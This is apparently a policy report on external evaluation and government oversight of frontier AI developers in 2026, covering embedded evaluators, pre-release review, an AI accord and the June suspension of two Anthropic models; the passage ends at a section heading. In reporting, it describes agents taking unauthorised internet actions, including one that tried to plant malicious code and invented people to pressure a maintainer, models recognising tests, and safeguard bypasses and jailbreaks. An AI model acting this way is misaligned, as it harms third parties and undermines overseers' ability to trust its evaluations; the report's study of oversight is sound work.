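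The six-person METR team has company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic says the team can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as the company's own risk assessment staff. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions. It can, however, require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

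Anthropic pays Accenture, its outside evaluator, and admits that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture also makes money by helping other businesses use AI, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with a leading developer. METR has traditionally refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits.

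None of these evaluators has announced any power to stop a company from acting. If the METR team saw Anthropic preparing a reckless release, it could object and publish what it saw, but Anthropic could still go ahead.

The first major result since the team arrived was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on several months of work. AP (2026) summarised it as finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore knew what kind of evidence was missing but could not check METR's conclusions against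 it.

Amodei now wants embedded evaluators to be one of five elements of federal AI law. Anthropic could end the present arrangement, an odd feature that a legal requirement would address.

### OpenAI's narrower version

Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms are more restrictive than Altman promised.

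Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks, starting in early December, to examine OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for more access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this access is "not comparable" to employee-level access. Transluce may study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about it. This is a serious gap because outsiders know least about internal models.

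Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months. They are studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control and whether anyone would notice. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts the team but whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. This rule will probably make engineers hesitate to share awkward information. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

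Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). METR has more freedom in examining its subject, OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, because it sets its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

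OpenAI replied to the critics that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Its arrangement does have one feature worth copying. Transluce's unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, and Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a one-month assessment in which Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave outsiders access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. Signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have since pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

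### Resident inspectors in other industries

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The US government also keeps inspectors at nuclear power plants and weapons factories. Unlike METR, these supervisors and inspectors can stay even if the company wants them to leave.

| Where | Right of access | Limits on staying | After a serious finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power plant | Federal rules require immediate access, equal to that of plant employees | About seven years at one site | The regulator can order a shutdown |
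| Large bank | Statute opens all the bank's affairs to examiners, who can question officers under oath | Agencies rotate lead examiners, typically after about five years | The regulator can order changes, impose fines or remove managers |
| Defence factory | Contracts let the government inspect goods during manufacture | Military officers move on regularly; civilians may stay longer | The government can refuse delivery or withhold payment |
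| Anthropic (METR team) | The company's permission | None announced | METR can publish, with redactions |

Nuclear plants come closest to what Amodei described. Staff are not allowed to warn one another that an inspector has arrived. Inspectors report to a regional office and do not usually shut a plant themselves, but the regulator can give orders.

Even so, resident inspectors miss things. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin liner. Inspectors had seen signs of leaking acid but had not recognised how serious they were. JPMorgan had roughly 100 government examiners on its premises in 2012 but lost about $6 billion in an investment office where none were stationed. An evaluator who follows model training closely could similarly overlook a badly isolated test.

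Finding a problem may not be enough to get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings. Its examiners had noticed many of the weaknesses, but their superiors were slow to force the bank to fix them.

Rotation is meant to keep inspectors from adopting the company's point of view. Banking law also bars senior examiners, for one year, from taking jobs at a bank they recently oversaw. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. The rotation rule would be harder to copy, because an evaluator who leaves Anthropic has few places to go except a competitor, and would take along knowledge that Anthropic would like to keep. A longer ban on joining another developer might help, but it would make the job less attractive.

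### Government examiners first, private verifiers later

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), starts with government examiners. It would cover developers that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each developer would have to name an officer responsible for its safety framework, and the examiners would check that officer's work.

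The examiners would check whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework meets federal minimum standards. Private firms might eventually help with the first check, but ARI would never let them decide the second, which is a judgement about how much danger the public should accept.

Some government staff would test the models, and a separate team would examine how the company works, modeled on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks. The two groups would catch different failures. Testing can show that a model crossed a threshold and the developer did nothing, while examiners can find cases where the developer never ran the test.

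Private verifiers would come in gradually, one area of risk at a time, after an official such as the Commerce Secretary certified that enough of them were good enough:

1. At first the government does all the examinations.
2. Next, the government and one accredited verifier, chosen by the developer, each examine the company.
3. Finally, two verifiers do most of the work. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

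A verifier chosen by the developer has a reason to be lenient, so pairing it with a second examiner is a useful safeguard. A marked difference between their findings would prompt a review, and the verifier could lose its accreditation if it had acted in bad faith. Developers would pay fees into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the verifiers and cap the share of a verifier's income that could come from one developer. The government would keep doing some examinations itself, partly so that it could still judge the quality of the private ones.

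ARI would give verifiers some protection from lawsuits while the government was checking the same things, and withdraw that protection as their work became the main safeguard. The plan would work even if a good market in verification never appeared, but it depends on Congress passing a law and on the government hiring people whom AI companies also want.

### Objections and replies

Good evidence supports the long-standing worry about examiners who are chosen and paid by the company they examine. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied auditors who measured factory pollution. Under the normal system, each factory hired its own auditor, and the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors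 at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

Smokestack emissions are much easier to measure than a model's intentions, so the effect might be smaller in AI. But the experiment still supports ARI's fund and government-assigned verifiers, and it counts against Anthropic paying Accenture directly.

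Friendship can compromise an examiner as well. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. He or she quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them, and argues that METR would probably fail the independence rules for accountants. That may be true, but METR has publicly told Anthropic that its reasoning was inadequate, which a captive examiner would avoid. Gyges's other complaint, that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority, is harder to answer.

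A drawback of letting examiners inside a company is that some of what they learn stays secret. Anthropic said that its November redactions protected information that could speed up other developers. That is a fair reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would add to the danger METR was studying. But the public then has to trust METR's judgement, and Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. An accountant can give a short opinion because people know roughly how accounts work, but evaluators of frontier models are still inventing their methods, and other researchers cannot correct mistakes they cannot see. Giving an unredacted copy to a government agency with technical staff would solve part of the problem.

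Too few people are also qualified to do this work. METR is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any problem it tends to overlook may be missed at both companies. The money promised by Anthropic and Accenture could pay to train more evaluators, but that will take years. In the meantime, it makes sense to assign the available evaluators to the riskiest activities, such as large internal tests of autonomous agents, and leave routine paperwork to ordinary auditors.

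Companies worry that every outsider is another possible source of leaks. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents at METR itself. Attackers stole a key to public models in March, and in May they probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive but treated both incidents as near misses. Having evaluators work on the company's premises and equipment, as METR does at Anthropic, removes much of this risk. It also lets the company see what the evaluators are looking at, so they need some private way to keep notes and talk to staff.

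### Questions to ask about an independent review

A company that announces an independent review should be able to answer these:

- Did the examiner review a document, audit procedures, test the model or work inside the company? A company can easily let the public assume the most demanding of these.
- Who chose the examiner, who pays, and who could end the work tomorrow?
- What did the examiner ask for and not get? Transluce has promised to publish this for its OpenAI pilot.
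- Could the examiner study models that only employees use, and talk to staff whom management had not selected?
- Did the review finish before the decision it was supposed to inform?
- How much of the important evidence is missing from the public version, and was the examiner free to say so?
- Who received the full version, and can they stop a release?
- Has this examiner ever published a conclusion that the company would have preferred to keep quiet?

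## Government review before release

In pre-release review, government staff test a model before the developer offers it to customers or the public. The strongest reason for this review is that a government can compare the information a model can provide with what a hostile state already knows. An examiner such as METR can read a company's private risk report but cannot make that comparison.

### What only a government can test

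Suppose a model solves a problem in making a nerve agent. The company's chemists can check whether the solution works, but they can't tell whether the same problem has held up a foreign weapons programme for years. Only intelligence agencies would know that, and it greatly affects how dangerous the solution is.

Nuclear weapons risks are even harder for a company to test for, because US law treats much of the knowledge of how to design these weapons as secret as soon as anyone works it out. Staff without clearance could not lawfully have the answers needed to grade a good test. Anthropic therefore let the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, test its models starting in 2024. In 2025, the two built a filter to separate dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's question about reactors. The agency supplied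 a list of warning signs that it could share without revealing the secrets behind them. In early trials on artificial conversations, the filter classified about 96% correctly.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects US military networks, has a similar advantage in cyber. It has information about foreign hackers that companies lack, and it can test models on networks that companies aren't allowed to access. It has been using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

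A government that tests several developers' models can also compare them. A developer may sincerely think its model is ordinary because it has never seen its rivals' unreleased models.

### Access, time and secure computers

To measure what a model can do, testers need a version with its safeguards weakened or removed. If the ordinary version refuses to write an attack, testers learn little about whether it could write one, and anyone who steals the weights can remove the refusals. Testers also need the finished version, to see how easily a determined user could bypass the safeguards it will be released with.

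These needs conflict over timing. Testers can judge the safeguards only when the company has nearly finished them, but a test of the model's abilities is most useful months earlier, while the company can still change its plans. Testing time also varies by subject. Testers can run a cyber exercise in days, whereas Anthropic's laboratory trial in biology took so long that stronger models had appeared before it ended.

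The agency and the company each have a reason to want the tests run on their own systems. If the agency sends its questions to the company's servers, the company could learn which weapons or software flaws worry the agency. If the company sends the model to the agency, it must trust the agency to protect weights that may be worth billions of dollars. Defense One notes that "access" could mean a service the company controls, a copy inside a government system, or testing on classified networks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that storing sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

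### The testing agreements

The American arrangements began in August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, an office in the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. That November the institute set up a task force with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, among others, to involve their specialists. The institute and its British counterpart also published their tests of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1.

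The Trump administration renamed the office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that the office kept testing models, though many had expected it to shift from safety to speeding up AI. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and related research. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Meta had notably not signed an agreement, and in June the White House pressed it to do so (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*).

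These agreements are all voluntary, and CAISI has no power to block a release. Its independence is also open to doubt. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lost the job of director after four days, and Chris Fall replaced him. A director who can lose the job that quickly may hesitate to report that a politically favoured company has built something dangerous.

Access within the government was uneven too. In April the NSA and CAISI had Mythos Preview, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) did not (Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026)). CISA helps hospitals, banks and utilities defend themselves, so it perhaps had the most practical use for the results. By May the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should do the testing (Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026)).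 In June the president largely settled the dispute in the spy agencies' favour.

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. Section 3 covers frontier models.

Section 3(a) requires the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to build a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber abilities of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". There are good reasons for secrecy, since published test questions would soon end up in training data and could show adversaries what the NSA knows. But developers cannot plan for a threshold they cannot see. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) suggests copying export controls, which for decades have used public measures such as the length of encryption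 keys while officials kept their own methods secret. Training compute is the obvious public measure for AI, though De Mooy accepts that it is only a rough screen, because a developer can make a model much more capable after its main training without using much more compute.

The NSA director decides which models are covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that the NSA can designate a model whether or not its developer cooperates. The Commerce Department consults on the design of the scheme, but the order gives it no named role in designating models and does not mention CAISI. The government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

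Under section 3(b), developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". A leaked draft allowed 90 days, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on LessWrong. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company could give access only two days before that release and still say it had taken part. The government gets access before the partners as well as the public, which is sensible because partners can leak or misuse a model.

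Mythos Preview shows how late a government review can begin. If partners received the model on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it, a 30-day review would have begun on 8 March. Anthropic had had its first Mythos-class models since February. The order also lets developers ask whether a model still under development would be covered, so a company can approach the government sooner, but it does not have to.

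Under the same section, the company and the government choose the trusted partners together. Section 2 requires CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber tools, including covered models "where appropriate". An American hospital left off Anthropic's list in April can therefore write to CISA, but it cannot insist on an answer, because section 5 says that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. De Mooy wrote that by August roughly 100 organisations had early access to models, still without published criteria.

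Section 3(c) rules out using the section to create a mandatory licence or any other compulsory approval before release. The administration gave up very little legally because, as Just Security explained, it could not lawfully have imposed such a scheme without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. Critics doubt that companies feel free to refuse, and some call the result licensing in all but name.

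### The framework that only participants have read

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework with developers. On 3 August a White House official said that they had met the deadline, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day staff from those companies and from Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller firms went to the White House to review it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part would get the details, though the order classifies only the benchmarking. The administration had still not published the framework in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know.

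Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on the meetings. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that covered models are closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that present a national security risk, and that the framework does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several offices carry out the review. The government keeps the model in a high-security environment and logs everyone who uses it. It has asked for versions as close to launch as possible, which helps testers judge what the public will get but leaves little time to fix serious problems.

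The most important reported term may be a limit on access to the model by "employees" during the 30-day review. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff. If that is right, the framework would restrict internal use, which most rules on release don't cover. But the limit would last only for the review, and staff may have been using the model for months before it began.

The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This is odd, because a check before release matters most when nobody can recall the model afterwards. The administration can justify excluding Chinese models, since a voluntary scheme could hardly reach developers that don't care about Washington's goodwill. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist who says it was never the right tool for them. That does not explain why American models are excluded too.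 On the day of the White House meeting, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said he wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source AI (Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026)). A government with that aim has a reason to avoid slowing the release of those models.

It is unclear whether the finished framework is in use. At the end of August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models" and was talking to developers. Defense One noted that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully running or had received any models. All the known American reviews under the order took place earlier, while officials were still writing the framework.

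### Reviews that changed something

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the clearest case of government review changing a release. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), and OpenAI released the model widely the next day.

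The review had no legal power to block a general release, but it delayed one by 13 days. Officials had put export controls on two of Anthropic's models two weeks before they made the request, which probably made it harder to refuse. The benefit of the delay is much less clear. The public would have good reason to value the review if testers found a danger and OpenAI fixed it, but the delay may have added very little safety if officials only wanted more time to look. De Mooy adds that nobody had defined when the review began, what would justify extending it or what would happen when time ran out.

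Google said on 21 July that it had also given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). There are no known changes to that release.

Better evidence comes from 2025, when companies described the faults that government testers had found. CAISI discovered two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them could take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The UK's institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of ways to get around its safeguards, mainly those against biological misuse, and some of the reports led to fixes.

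This case shows that government testers can find faults that a leading developer has missed, even without using classified knowledge. But CAISI found the weaknesses only after OpenAI had released the agent, so the case is not an example of successful review before release.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed a short voluntary agreement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Microsoft, which had signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May, did not sign this one.

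The accord calls for four layers of control over frontier models:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also ensures that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
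4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This design is close to the three lines of defence that banks use, with an outside auditor added. Any company that carried it out fully would be better run than most developers were in 2025, but none of the four layers gives the government a role. The signatories promised to meet regularly to agree on standards and accepted that laws may eventually make sense, but the text creates no legal duties.

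Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. His adviser David Sacks wrote that they were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei's description seems fairer. In Bovens's terms, the companies have accepted a standard of conduct, but the accord gives no outsider the right to demand an explanation when they fall short of it.

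### The British institute

The UK set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It is part of the science ministry and relies on developers' consent, because no British law requires them to hand over a model or delay a release.

The institute has been the more open of the two. In December 2025, after two years of testing, it reported that it had found a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably bypasses a model's safeguards, in every system it had tested. It also reported that its experts took about ten minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. These findings show the public that safeguards are improving but that determined experts can still beat them. A company would find it hard to make either claim as credibly about its own models.

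On 4 August 2026, the day of the White House meeting, the institute published findings that agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project, then invented people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm, Nextgov/FCW reported.

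The testers were partly at fault. According to Nolan, the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important cyber safeguards. It is now building network controls and live monitoring to catch such behaviour sooner. Testers have to remove safeguards to learn what a model can do, but removing them makes the test dangerous. In this case, the maintainer had not agreed to take part.

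Britain also divides the work differently. Its intelligence agencies have said that they have access to Mythos through the institute (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)), so a civilian science body deals with the company. The American order gives the NSA the lead role. The British approach makes it easier to publish results, although it may be slower when a finding depends on secret information.

The institute's weakness is that nearly all the companies it needs are American. In August it was unclear whether foreign governments counted as trusted partners under the US framework, and in October Conner was still asking whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with them. If it does, British testers could lose early access to a model because of a document their own government may not have seen.

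### What a review can miss

The order's benchmark measures only cyber ability. A model that gave expert help with a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking might never become a covered model. CAISI can still look at biology under its own agreements, and the August framework reportedly refers to national security risks more broadly. Nobody has publicly explained how the two relate.

Even a careful review can miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in a fraction *p* of its runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table compares this chance for 122 runs, the number in the British tests, and for 3,000 runs.

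| How often the behaviour occurs | Chance of seeing it in 122 runs | Chance of seeing it in 3,000 runs | Expected cases in a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 71% | Almost 100% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11% | 95% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 26% | 100 |

If a behaviour occurs once in 1,000 runs, testers who do 122 runs would probably miss it, yet a popular model would produce many cases within days of release. Testers can do better by concentrating on the situations most likely to go wrong, but they need time to identify them and then enough computing power to run a long task thousands of times.

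The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly tell the two apart. When testers examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it sometimes said it thought it was being tested. A reassuring result from such a model is weaker evidence, because it may show only how the model behaves when it believes it is being tested. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic or study what happens inside the model as it answers, but the latter requires much deeper access than an ordinary customer has.

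Reviews tied to release also come too late for models that only employees use, such as those behind the Hugging Face break-in. Testing a single model would not have reproduced that attack, because it took many agents sharing information. De Mooy wants reviewers to examine whole systems, including which tools the agents can access and how one failure could spread to others. That would be harder than testing a model alone, but it would come much closer to testing what went wrong in July.

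The most serious gap is that the order does not require anyone to act on a finding. If the NSA concludes that a model could disable a power grid, the order does not require the agency to tell the company or the company to respond. Cairncross argues that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours and that the government needs a flexible structure in which both sides can respond quickly. His objection is fair for technical thresholds, which do go out of date. But a rule requiring the government to report a serious danger to the developer, and the developer to answer before release, would work just as well for next year's models.

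### Who answers when a reviewed model does harm

Suppose the NSA reviews a model for 30 days and raises no objection, and six months later criminals use the model to shut down a water company. The developer still decided to release it. In court, the developer could cite the review as evidence that it had taken care, which would probably help, but following an official procedure is not normally a complete defence. The review might help the developer more politically, because ministers would be reluctant to criticise a company for releasing a model their own experts had examined.

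The government would be hard to sue over an AI model it had reviewed. After a fire on a Boeing 707 killed most of the people on board in 1973, the airline and victims' relatives claimed that federal officials had certified the plane carelessly. The Supreme Court blocked the claims in 1984 because officials had been free to judge how much checking to do. Four years later, the court let a family sue over a polio vaccine because they alleged that officials had licensed it without first receiving the required test data. The order requires no tests, so a claim over a reviewed AI model would be much more like the plane case. If Congress wanted the testers to be answerable in court, it could write a minimum set of tests into law.

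The NSA is still politically accountable, because its director answers to the defence secretary, the president and the intelligence committees of Congress. This gives the agency better standing than any company officer to decide for Americans. But the reported framework divides each review among officials from several offices, which brings back the problem of many hands, where it is hard to tell who is responsible for a decision.

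The NSA's independence is also questionable. It wants to use the models it reviews, so it has a reason to see them finished quickly. It also belongs to the Defense Department, which named Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax limits on military use. Anthropic sued in response, and could reasonably worry about handing an unreleased model to part of the department it is suing. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency to do the reviews instead. That agency would have less to gain from the outcome, though it would still need the NSA's knowledge.

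Whichever agency leads, one official should sign the conclusion of each review. The record should cover which version the testers had and for how long, what they could not test, what they found and what they asked the company to change. Someone at the company should sign the reply. Both documents could stay classified and still be available to an inquiry, so investigators would know whether the testers missed the danger or the company ignored their warning. But a signed warning would not stop a company from releasing the model, and once customers were using it, officials would need some other power to deal with it.

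## Stopping a model that is already in use

The US has no law written for recalling an AI model, so in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to order Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute both helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to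 foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that, according to a person close to the company, the government had also approved the release. Another company source said only that officials had not objected.

That week, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy told Bessent the same day that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading developer's models.

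The next day officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time the company received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic would face criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Both models were offline by about 10 pm.

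Anthropic's engineers spent much of the next two weeks in talks with officials. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he withdrew the whole order. The public got Fable 5 back the following day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help test them and a large amount of computing power. Executive Order 14409 had made early access voluntary just ten days before the letter.

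### What the two sides still dispute

An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A company source said the government called at 1 pm, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, and mentioned a "national security threat" without giving details. By the company source's account, the letter arrived about four hours and twenty minutes after the call.

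David Sacks, the White House adviser, says Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic says officials gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow way to bypass the safeguards. Both accounts could be largely true, since Amodei may have declined to withdraw the model over a flaw he thought minor before anyone had shown him why officials thought it serious.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Sacks said it made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce the same exploit code. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government had overreacted. But Anthropic ran the tests and chose Moussouris itself, and the government has not published its own analysis, so officials may have known of something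 worse. If Anthropic is right, the order removed an ability that attackers could still get from several other models.

Officials may have had other motives. Semafor reported that they suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, but could not establish why (Nolan, 2026, *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model*). Anthropic says the White House never raised this with it. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given about 50 more organisations access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Amazon's report may therefore have prompted a decision that some officials already wanted.

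Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, S&P Global (2026) reported. When a member asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

### The law behind the letter

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department controls exports of civilian technology that could have military uses. It normally publishes rules on which items need a licence, but it can also privately send one company an "is-informed" letter, which tells the company that it needs a licence for a particular item and takes effect at once. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls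 Directive"* (2026).

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) both confirm that the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cites two provisions. One is section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, on items that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Before the letter became public, Just Security had guessed that Commerce used a power over weapons of mass destruction. Lutnick named the risk of foreign spies but gave no facts to support it. Some early coverage reported this fear, and some reported that he had given no basis for the order.

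Neither provision fits the order well. Section 744.22(b) concerns military intelligence in a list of countries that includes China, Russia and Iran, while Lutnick's order covered every foreign person. Commerce could reply that a Chinese agent can open an account from Canada. That is a fair answer for Fable 5, which anyone could buy, but a weak one for Anthropic's own employees or for partners the government had already approved. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* also creates a presumption that the bureau will refuse a licence, which would have applied even to a Canadian hospital that wanted Fable 5 back.

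Section 4817 lets Commerce impose interim controls by informing a person that they need a licence. But according to the text on FindLaw, these controls apply to technology that the government has identified through an interagency process with a public comment period. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed that process. Kessler later told Congress that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. He was describing how his bureau issues is-informed letters, so his answer does not establish whether the government had ever properly identified the two models as an emerging technology.

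### Whether using a hosted model is an export

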